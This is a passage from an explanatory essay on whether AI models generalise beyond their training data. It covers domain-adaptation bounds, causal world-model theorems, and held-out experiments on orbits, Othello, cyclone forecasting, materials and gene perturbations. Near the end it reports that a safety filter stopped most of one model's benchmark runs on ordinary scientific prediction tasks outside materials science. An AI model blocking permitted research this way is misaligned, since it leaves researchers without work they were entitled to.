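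### How much worse a model can get

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put a limit on how far a model's error can rise under a distribution shift. Their result concerns yes-or-no predictions, so suppose the model predicts whether a reaction will give a usable yield. Its error is the share of reactions it gets wrong. For any model from a fixed class of models:

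error in new conditions ≤ error in training conditions + ½ × distance + λ

Here λ (lambda) is the smallest joint error that any one model in the class could reach, meaning its error in the training conditions plus its error in the new ones. If the training error is 0.05, the distance is 0.4 and λ is 0.02, the limit is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.27. A model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time now could be wrong up to 27 per cent of the time after the shift. (When people estimate the distance from samples, they have to add a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

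The distance is based on how much the rate at which two models in the class disagree changes between the old conditions and the new ones. It is twice the largest change for any pair, so a distance of 0.4 means that no pair's disagreement rate changes by more than 20 percentage points.

Suppose the model with the smallest joint error is wrong on 1 per cent of reactions in each set of conditions. The chemist's model is wrong on 5 per cent in the old conditions, so the two models can disagree on at most 6 per cent of reactions there. In the new conditions they can disagree on at most 26 per cent. Since the better model is wrong on 1 per cent of the new reactions, the chemist's model can be wrong on at most 27 per cent, which is the limit.

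Estimating the distance requires a list of the new reactions but not their outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which is easier when the two are further apart. They tried this on Amazon reviews, using models trained on reviews of one type of product to recognise favourable reviews of clothing. The models made more errors when the original product type was further from clothing. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, so the limit's numerical value was no use, but the limit was better at showing which shifts were worse.

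Nobody can estimate λ this way, because part of it is an error rate in the new conditions, and measuring that requires correct answers from those conditions. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those answers wouldn't need to adapt the old model. They assumed that λ was negligible for product reviews, because favourable words are favourable whatever the product.

The chemist can't assume this. Suppose the new reactions are the old ones run at 90 degrees instead of 60, and 30 per cent of them now fail because the catalyst breaks down. If the models in the class ignore temperature, the old and new inputs look the same to them, so the distance is zero. But every such model gives a reaction the same answer at both temperatures, so it must be wrong about those 30 per cent at one of them, and λ is at least 0.3. If the class includes models that use temperature freely, one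 of them may be right about every reaction at both temperatures, which would make λ zero. But two such models can agree about every reaction at 60 degrees and disagree about every reaction at 90. The distance is then 2, the largest possible, and the limit rises above 100 per cent. A chemist who compared only the inputs would notice the problem with the flexible models but not with the ones that ignore temperature.

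### Why robust agents need causal models

A model could cope with the change if it had learned how heat affects catalysts. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that copes with enough changes must have learned cause-and-effect relationships of this kind.

They study an *agent*, a system that makes a decision to get a high *utility*, a number that scores the outcome. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. An *intervention* is an outside change to the process that generates the data, such as fixing a reactor's temperature at 90 degrees or raising it 10 degrees above what it would have been. A mixture of interventions applies each one with a certain probability. A *causal model* combines a graph, in which arrows run from each cause to its direct effects, with the probability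 of each variable given its direct causes. Anyone who has the model can calculate the result of any such intervention.

In their proof, Richens and Everitt recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. In an invented example with two variables, a reactor either runs hot or stays cool overnight, and its catalyst either survives or breaks down. In the morning, an agent decides whether to load an expensive ingredient without being able to observe either variable. Loading gains 1 if the catalyst survived and loses 1 if it broke down, while not loading gives 0. A researcher knows these payoffs but none of the probabilities.

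The researcher tells the agent that, with probability q, someone forced the reactor to run hot, and that otherwise someone made sure the catalyst was intact. If heat breaks the catalyst with probability p, the expected value of loading is:

q(1 − 2p) + (1 − q) = 1 − 2pq

A perfect agent loads as long as this is positive, so it stops when q reaches 1/(2p). If the researcher raises q in small steps and the agent stops loading at 0.625, p must be 0.8.

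The researcher then asks about a mix of two cases, one where someone forces the reactor to stay cool and, this time, one where someone deliberately breaks the catalyst. The expected value of loading is now 2q(1 − p) − 1, where p is the chance of a breakdown in a cool reactor. If the agent starts loading at a q of about 0.556, p is 0.1. Since breakdowns are more likely when someone forces the reactor to run hot, the graph has an arrow from temperature to catalyst, and it can't also have an arrow back because these graphs allow no loops.

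Finally, the researcher replaces the forced cooling with an ordinary night and keeps the rest of that question the same. If the agent now starts loading at about 0.658, the catalyst breaks down on 24 per cent of ordinary nights. This means the reactor runs hot on 20 per cent of nights, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The researcher has now worked out the whole causal model by observing only whether the agent loaded the ingredient.

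Richens and Everitt's Theorem 1 extends this to any finite number of variables. For almost all decision tasks of this type, the best decisions under every mixture of interventions determine the graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. The exceptions arise from coincidences, such as a variable changing the utility's spread but never its average.

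By Theorem 2, if an imperfect agent's regret always stays below some small amount, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The possible error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from its graph. Theorem 3 is the converse. A causal model is enough to work out the best decisions under these interventions, and an approximately correct one is enough to work out nearly the best. Together, the theorems imply that an agent with low regret under all these shifts has learned an approximate causal model, whatever its design or training.

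This also limits what an agent can learn from observation. Records may show that hot nights and broken catalysts go together, but heat could be breaking the catalysts, or failing catalysts could be making the reactor run hot. Without further assumptions, an agent can't tell which from the records alone, so no training method that uses only those records can guarantee low regret under every intervention. Language models have one advantage, because their training text includes reports of experiments in which someone deliberately set the temperature.

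### What the proof assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under interventions on every variable in the environment and under every mixture of those interventions. Nobody could test a real system on all of them.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has happened, as when the researcher describes what happened overnight. It still applies to an agent that can cope without this information, because that agent could be given the information and ignore it.

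*Causal sufficiency* means that any common cause of two or more variables in the set is also in the set, although the agent doesn't have to observe every variable. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that some shifts don't fit their framework, including changes to the set of variables. For example, the theorem doesn't apply if a contaminant gets into the reactor and no variable represents it. Many new mechanisms probably also involve something that no variable represents.

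The proof also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This assumption fits a system that only predicts or classifies, but not one that controls the heater. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result without this assumption, for agents that act on their surroundings, such as a factory robot that moves around and uses tools.

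### Agents that pursue long-term goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment can also require a *world model*. Here, a world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The paper assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the environment's rules never change, and that every state is reachable from every other.

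Their agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of some transition, anyone can use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose heating a catalyst breaks it with probability 0.8, and the agent achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible success rate. The estimate of that probability is then within 0.2 of the truth for goals of 11 steps, within about 0.06 for 101 steps and within 0.02 for 1,001 steps. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the estimate is still within 0.02 for goals of 8,001 steps.

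The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, it can commit to heating 100 catalysts and breaking at most 70, or to heating 100 and breaking more than 70. Raising the threshold from 70 step by step shows where the agent switches, which for a good agent will be near 80.

This method fails for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that every other method would fail too. Such an agent can make the best choice at each step without its choices containing any information about the probabilities.

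If an event's true probability is 1 in 1,000, the same agent with goals of 101 steps could give an estimate that is off by 5 in 1,000. An agent may therefore be very competent by this definition and still be badly wrong about a rare accident.

In a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the world models recovered from them. Those models were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

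This theorem is weaker than Richens and Everitt's for predictions about changed conditions. Suppose the state includes the temperature and the catalyst's condition. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each next combination is, even if it doesn't know whether heat breaks the catalyst or a broken catalyst produces heat. Someone who then changes the cooling system needs to know which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

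### Extensions in 2026

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of these assumptions. The agent may choose at random, and its regret has to be low only on average. In an environment that the agent fully observes, its choices still reveal approximately what each action does. They don't in general reveal *counterfactuals*, such as whether a catalyst that broke in a hot reactor would have survived in a cool one.

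When part of the environment is hidden, we learn even less from simple bets. An agent that bets on a breakdown shows only that it treats a breakdown as more likely than not, and it would make the same bet at 60 per cent as at 90. Nayebi proves that we can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between the same bet and lotteries with different odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05.

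Nayebi also emphasises that an agent has to learn only the distinctions that its tasks test. If no task depends on whether a catalyst can tolerate heat, an agent can perform its tasks perfectly without learning anything about the catalyst's heat tolerance.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose two catalysts look identical, but one works best at 90 degrees and the other breaks down there. An agent that does nearly as well as possible with both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them when it sets the temperature. So if nothing in the agent's earlier observations differs between the two catalysts, no agent can do well with both. A prediction about an untested situation can face the same limit. A chemist with a perfect causal model of both catalysts still couldn't predict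 whether the one in the reactor will break down at 90 degrees without a way to find out which one it is.

### Applying the theorems to a real system

The world-model theorems all show that if an agent is competent across a rich enough set of shifts or goals, its behaviour contains a model of its environment. They don't show that any particular system is that competent. They also don't show how the agent makes its decisions, because a researcher may be able to calculate a world model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent never uses one to plan.

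The chemist also risks circular reasoning. The theorem applies only if the model is competent under every intervention on temperature, including setting the reactor to 90 degrees. Anyone who had confirmed this would already know how well the model does at 90 and wouldn't need the theorem.

Real tests cover only some interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of shifts has still learned part of the causal model, although their theorems don't establish how much. Success under even a few interventions is better evidence than the same success on ordinary test data. The classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves, for example, would fail if someone changed the backgrounds.

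How far such evidence extends depends on what is new about the situation. In the reactor example, the researcher can calculate that a heater that runs hot half the time would break the catalyst on 45 per cent of nights. Nobody asked the agent about that heater, but it only mixes familiar conditions in a new proportion. The recovered model includes just two temperatures, hot and cool, so it gives no probability of a breakdown in a reactor that runs hotter than either. To predict what happens there, the researcher would have to add an assumption, such as that breakdowns become more likely as the temperature rises, which the agent's decisions so far could not confirm.

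## Experiments that keep part of the world out of a model's training

A chemist who already has results at 90 degrees can leave them out of a model's training and then check the model's predictions against them. The chemist knows exactly what is new to the model. This test is much harder with a commercial language model, because nobody outside the company can search the model's trillions of training tokens for a report of the same reaction.

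Leaving out data can also make a model worse simply by giving it less to learn from. A careful experimenter therefore trains two more models for comparison, one on all the data and one with the same number of cases removed at random. If both predict the deliberately omitted cases well and only the model trained without them fails, the gap is the likely cause. Each model has to be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of computation, so these experiments mostly use small networks or specialised scientific models. Simulated worlds are the easiest place to start because the researchers chose the laws and can work out the right answer to any question.

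### A network that predicts orbits

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also answers other questions, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the gravitational force between the planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict planets' positions had also learned something like Newton's law of gravitation.

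The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems absent from training, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planets don't move. But these solar systems were generated the same way as the training ones, so the predictions were interpolation. The researchers had withheld force from the training data entirely.

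The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network, which means they continued its training on a small new dataset. This contained the true forces at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and the network predicted the rest badly. A much simpler method, which looked up the two most similar known cases, did well with the same 1 per cent, but it had the advantage of being given the true masses, positions and velocities. The few examples were therefore enough for a method whose inputs already described the planets in Newton's terms.

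In a larger test on thousands of solar systems, the researchers used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. Three of these, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), didn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time from the simple method's predictions. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the network probably wasn't calculating nested cosines, but the results show that its predictions didn't follow any single law.

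A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the positions contain almost no information about one of the quantities in Newton's formula. That doesn't seem to explain the network's failure, because the network also failed in the test on our own solar system, where the researchers had removed the effect of mass by rescaling the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a wrong law.

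A smaller trial tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but wasn't told that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. The trial covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### The inductive bias probe

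A network could get forces wrong and still have learned other parts of the physics, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test of a network's inductive bias. A network that has learned how a world works should favour answers that depend on that world's *state*, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For planets, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

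The *inductive bias probe* fine-tunes a network on many small, invented datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. It then checks which new cases the network treats alike. When there are only two possible answers, the probe uses two measures:

- R-IB is the share of pairs in the same state that get the same prediction.
- D-IB is the share of pairs in different states that get different predictions.

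Suppose a counter moves along a line, starting at position 1. In sequence A it moves right and then stays for two turns, and in sequence B it stays, moves right and stays. Both end at position 2. In sequence C it moves right twice and stays, and in sequence D it stays and then moves right twice, so both end at position 3. A researcher labels each position 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on other labelled sequences, and asks it to label A, B, C and D. There are four ways to label the two positions, and the network might give these answers:

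| Label of position 2 | Label of position 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B are in the same state, as are C and D, so these two pairs give eight comparisons over the four datasets. The predictions match in seven of them, so R-IB is 0.875. The other four pairs are in different states and give 16 comparisons. The predictions differ in six of them (four in the second row and two in the third), so D-IB is 0.375.

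A perfect learner would get an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.5, because the two positions have the same label in half of the datasets. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that a perfect learner gets 1 on both. A network that answered 0 to everything would get a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, so neither measure is enough alone.

Orbits vary continuously, so two are almost never in exactly the same state. The probe therefore compares the network with an ideal learner that knows the state, and checks whether both treat the same orbits as similar. Across 100 invented datasets, the network made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different ones for orbits in nearly the same state.

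### Othello and moves along a line

The researchers also ran the probe on networks trained to continue sequences of moves along a line. These networks did well when the line had two positions and worse as it got longer. With five positions, the transformer's most likely next move was always legal, but it scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

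The results were worse for Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. A transformer trained on the move lists of 20 million games produced a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, and scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. A transformer with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on games had not given the network a bias towards the true state of the board.

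The network seems to have learned which moves are legal instead. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and confusing them does little harm to a network that only has to predict the next move. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 for pairs that didn't. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, many of the incorrect boards still allowed the correct moves. We would expect this from Nayebi's theorem, since an agent has to learn only the distinctions that its tasks test.

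The network may still contain the missing information. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear formula can read the state of each square from inside another Othello transformer with about 99 per cent accuracy, if it labels discs "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. A network can therefore represent the board without relying on that representation when it learns something new from a few examples.

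Training on games was also more useful than the probe scores suggest. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which player had more discs, the one already trained on games was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the one that wasn't. A network with a low probe score doesn't generalise from the board as an ideal learner would, but it may still have learned a lot that helps.

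### Whether the network's design caused the failure

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure on orbits partly to how the network received its data. The original design cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and represented every bin by a separate token. Each token is initially represented by random numbers, so the representations of neighbouring bins start out no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

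The original network had learned the planets' coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from its tokens, they got an R² of 0.86. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.) In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that can't locate the planets accurately can't calculate their distances from the sun, so it can't calculate the force either.

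They studied the problem in a simpler world of points moving back and forth along a line. If V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens, the error in the network's map of space was approximately:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The formula behind this estimate comes from small networks with at most 1,024 bins, and extra data helped less at larger scales.

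Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have similar representations from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that a network predicting a long orbit has to use its own predictions as inputs, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins for every size of training set.

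Even then, the network's internal activity resembled Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses more than Newton's explanation of them by a force. When the network received the last 100 positions, the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from this activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they gave it only the last two positions, the results reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

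The equation of motion explains why a short window has this effect. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, a(t) is its acceleration and Δt is a short time step, then:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions has to work out this term itself from the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

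The researchers did put some of the physics in by hand. The two-position window assumes that a planet's position and velocity are enough to determine its next position, which is part of Newton's mechanics, but the network still had to learn the inverse-square law. The smooth coordinates and the noise are less of a concern, because they would suit almost any moving object. In earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, a network recovered the law of gravity with much more of the physics built in, including all of Newton's laws of motion.

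The researchers chose a window of two because they knew what kind of law they were looking for. A longer window predicted orbits better, so they would have picked one if they had chosen by accuracy alone. Someone studying a system with unknown laws could not use such knowledge to choose the window.

The short window also works only because every sun in this simulation has the same mass. A heavier sun would bend the path of a planet with the same position and velocity more sharply, so two positions wouldn't be enough to predict the third. The suns in the original experiment varied in mass. Although the force can be read from inside the new network, the Othello results show that a network may not use such information in a new task. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to do better in radically new conditions, but they describe this as speculation. A network that has learned how one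 sun pulls at each point may not have learned that the pulls of two suns add up.

The testing method may also contribute to the poor results. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a network to a new task can corrupt the physics it had already learned. If so, a network could predict forces poorly after fine-tuning even though it had represented them well before.

### Weather models trained without strong storms

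Researchers can test a weather model by withholding some of the atmosphere's history from its training, even though nobody can simulate the real atmosphere perfectly to check its answers. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet is an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to make longer forecasts. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

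A tropical cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. From the data for 1979 to 2015, the researchers removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three levels of the hurricane scale. They made four other training sets for comparison and trained five copies of the model on each set. Training each copy took about a week on four specialised chips. They tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

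| Removed from training | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, sparing strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms throughout the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals |
| Strong storms in one ocean basin only | Pressure fell well below 970 for many storms |

When a forecast began with a storm that was already stronger than any tropical storm in training, the model predicted that it would weaken. It did this for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds actually rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day. An error like that could leave people without a warning. Removing a random quarter of the data made little difference, so the failure came from the missing storms rather than from the smaller training set. The problem did not show up in the model's usual scores, because it predicted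 ordinary weather and the paths of storms about as well as the other models.

The weakest test storm was much stronger than the strongest tropical cyclone left in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would fail on a storm only slightly stronger than those it had learned from. Its forecasts did go a little below 988 hPa. The training data still included storms outside the tropics, which often reach pressures that low. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. Pressure and wind are also related differently in the two kinds of storm, which may be why training on one didn't help the model predict the other.

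The model did much better when strong tropical storms were missing from only one ocean. On 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the copies trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the copies trained on everything. A strong storm there was a new combination of familiar factors, since their training data included strong storms elsewhere and other weather in the Western Pacific.

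### Records that come from one place

An AI model can seem to extrapolate when it is using training examples from other places. In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 kilometres across. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres, but two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

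Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found many storms similar to Dubai's, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They call learning from such storms *translocation*, and use "extrapolation" only for learning from weaker storms in the same place. To test which explained GraphCast's forecast of the Dubai storm, they fine-tuned the model on data in which no similar storm outside Dubai had more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to just above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

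This is good evidence that examples from elsewhere affect the forecast for Dubai. It says less about whether GraphCast can extrapolate, because the researchers lowered the rainfall totals in those storms instead of removing the storms. Even a network that could extrapolate well would have learned to predict too little rain after training on powerful storms with falsely low totals. The tropical cyclone experiment is better evidence about extrapolation because it removed the strong storms.

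A forecast that is too low doesn't by itself show that extrapolation failed. GraphCast predicted 30 to 60 millimetres of rain for five other storms that brought more than 90 millimetres, even though it had trained on similar storms with up to 126 millimetres. These models tend to smooth out small-scale detail, so they underestimate heavy local rain.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI weather models on events from 2018 and 2020 that were more extreme than any in the models' training data for the same place and calendar month. These included 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. HRES, a leading physical model, predicted the heat, cold and wind records better than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at nearly all lead times, even though most of the AI models beat it on average weather. The AI models'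 errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Choosing events because they turned out to be extreme can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, so the researchers also chose events by what each model had forecast, and HRES still did better.

Many of these events were new to the models only in some respects. A record temperature for April may be normal for July, or for a city further south, so the training data could contain many similar temperatures. The models still made large errors, so translocation probably works only in some cases.

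More recent AI models are considerably better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI model FGN with a leading physical system on storms from 2025. FGN forecast the storm's location better for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms scored, but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which also trained on a database of past cyclones. On average, its forecasts of a storm's path, strength and size are as good as those that other leading models make at least a day later. But neither evaluation withheld strong storms from training, so we can't tell whether these models could forecast a cyclone stronger than any in their training data.

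### Materials with a missing element

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, the researchers took each element in turn, removed all materials that contained it, trained models on the rest and predicted the formation energies of the removed materials. Most of the tests were easy because the training data covered similar materials, but a few were not. The reference energies came from quantum-mechanical calculations, so even a perfect score would show agreement with those calculations and not with measurements.

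The researchers first tested the models on a random fifth of one database. ALIGNN, a neural network that represents atoms and their bonds, had an R² of 0.996, and boosted trees, a method that combines many simple decision rules, had 0.979. When they withheld one element at a time from training, ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 for 85 per cent of the elements, and the trees for 68 per cent.

The worst results were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, R² was negative, so always predicting the average would have been more accurate. But ALIGNN's errors were largely in one direction. Its predictions for oxygen compounds were too high, but their correlation with the true energies was 0.9. Someone who only wanted to know which compounds had the lowest energies could still have used them.

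Withholding an element from a model's training data leaves a larger gap for some elements than for others. In one database, the remaining training data covered 76 per cent of the materials that contained magnesium but only 13 per cent of those that contained oxygen. For the oxygen materials, R² was above 0.9 inside the covered region and close to 0 outside it.

Predicting crystals with a withheld type of symmetry was even easier, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 every time. A slightly stretched cubic crystal no longer counts as cubic but is still almost the same material, so removing every cubic crystal leaves many near-copies in the training data.

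Expanding the training set from 10,000 materials to a million, none of them containing hydrogen, increased the model's average error on hydrogen compounds about fivefold.

One predictor, built on a language model, did well on the random test but came last for most of the withheld elements. The researchers suggest that it treats each element's name as an arbitrary token, the same problem the orbit network had with its bins. The other models describe an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, so an element missing from their training data can still fall between elements that were included. Their success therefore depends partly on what chemists already knew about the elements.

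### Gene experiments and simple rules

A model's high score on withheld cases is less impressive if a simple rule scores just as well. Biologists can turn a gene's activity up or down and measure how thousands of other genes respond, and several AI models are meant to predict the results of such experiments before anyone runs them. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of these models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

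Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors used data from an experiment in which researchers had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this with five random splits.

The simplest useful baseline adds up the separate effects. Suppose a gene has an activity of 5 in untreated cells (on a logarithmic scale), 6 after activating gene A and 7 after activating gene B. The baseline predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 when both are activated. It uses no data on pairs, but its error was substantially lower than that of all seven models.

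Both genes in each test pair had appeared alone in training, so only the combinations were new. Adding the two genes' separate effects predicts the result well for most pairs. The exceptions are *interactions*, where the result differs from the sum by more than chance would explain. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 measurements, or about 4 per cent. No model was better at finding them than another baseline, which predicts that activating the genes changes nothing. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and those predictions were usually wrong.

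Predicting the effect of altering a gene that was never altered in the training data should be harder. The researchers tested this on three more datasets with two other baselines, a linear model and one that always predicts the average response to the gene alterations in training. None of the AI models consistently beat either baseline.

Only a linear model first trained on other experiments in which researchers altered genes consistently beat the rest. For two of the three datasets, those experiments used a different type of cell. Data from millions of cells with no altered genes were much less useful. One possible reason, suggested by Richens and Everitt's theorem, is that observations alone often can't determine what an intervention will do.

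Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and that some of the genetic changes may not have worked as intended. They also asked the developers of the AI models to check their code. Others have since reached similar conclusions. *Systema* found that simple averages do about as well as three established models on unseen genes across ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple baseline that beats the best deep-learning methods. On the related task of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known treatment, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a calibration method without a neural network does at least as well as deep-learning models on four datasets.

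The choice of score also matters. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer comparisons in which the large pretrained models do better on some measures, and considers the question open. It recommends choosing a measure to suit the intended use. For example, a laboratory looking for pairs of genes that strengthen each other would learn little from an average error over 1,000 genes, because a rule that only adds up separate effects can do well on that measure but cannot find such pairs.

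## Predicting experiments before their results are known

Only someone who trains a model can withhold data from it, so a chemist who uses a commercial model can instead ask it to predict the results of an experiment that nobody has published. The model can't recall those results or find them online, and measuring them shows whether the prediction was right. This is a stricter test than asking experts to rate the prediction's plausibility, because they may rate a well-argued mistake highly.

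Structural biologists have long used tests like this. In the CASP competition, organisers withhold newly measured protein structures while research teams submit predictions. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that can search the web, write code and run calculations. Earlier tests of language models on laboratory results, such as SciPredict, mostly asked single questions and allowed no tools.

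An unpublished result, like the materials that contained a withheld element, can still closely resemble cases in the training data. A model can't recall such a result, but it may still predict it easily.

### Ranking laboratory experiments

In each Science Prediction Universe task, an agent reads descriptions of a group of experiments and predicts how they rank on a measured outcome. In one task, 13 copper-catalysed reactions differed only in the base added, and the agent had to rank them by yield. Agents had up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access. A separate grader with no network connection held the measured values. It scored only the rankings, so a persuasive report couldn't raise the score.

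The score is a *rank correlation*. If d is the difference between an experiment's predicted rank and its measured rank, and n is the number of experiments, then without ties:

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. Suppose five reactions, from lowest to highest yield, are A, B, C, D and E, and an agent ranks them C, A, D, B, E. The rank differences are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, so their squares add to 10 and the score is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The agent put seven of the ten pairs in the right order.

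The 100 public tasks come from 85 papers published in Nature journals between January 2025 and August 2026. The other 16 tasks are private and come from four series of unpublished experiments on antibodies, reaction conditions and battery electrolytes. Tu and colleagues tested thirteen configurations, each combining a model, agent software and an effort setting.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the public tasks, 0.478, adjusted for which tasks each configuration completed. It completed only 44 of the 100 tasks because a safety filter stopped most of its runs outside materials science. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at medium effort, completed all 100 and averaged 0.431. The weakest configuration averaged 0.227. The median run ordered 64 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for random rankings.

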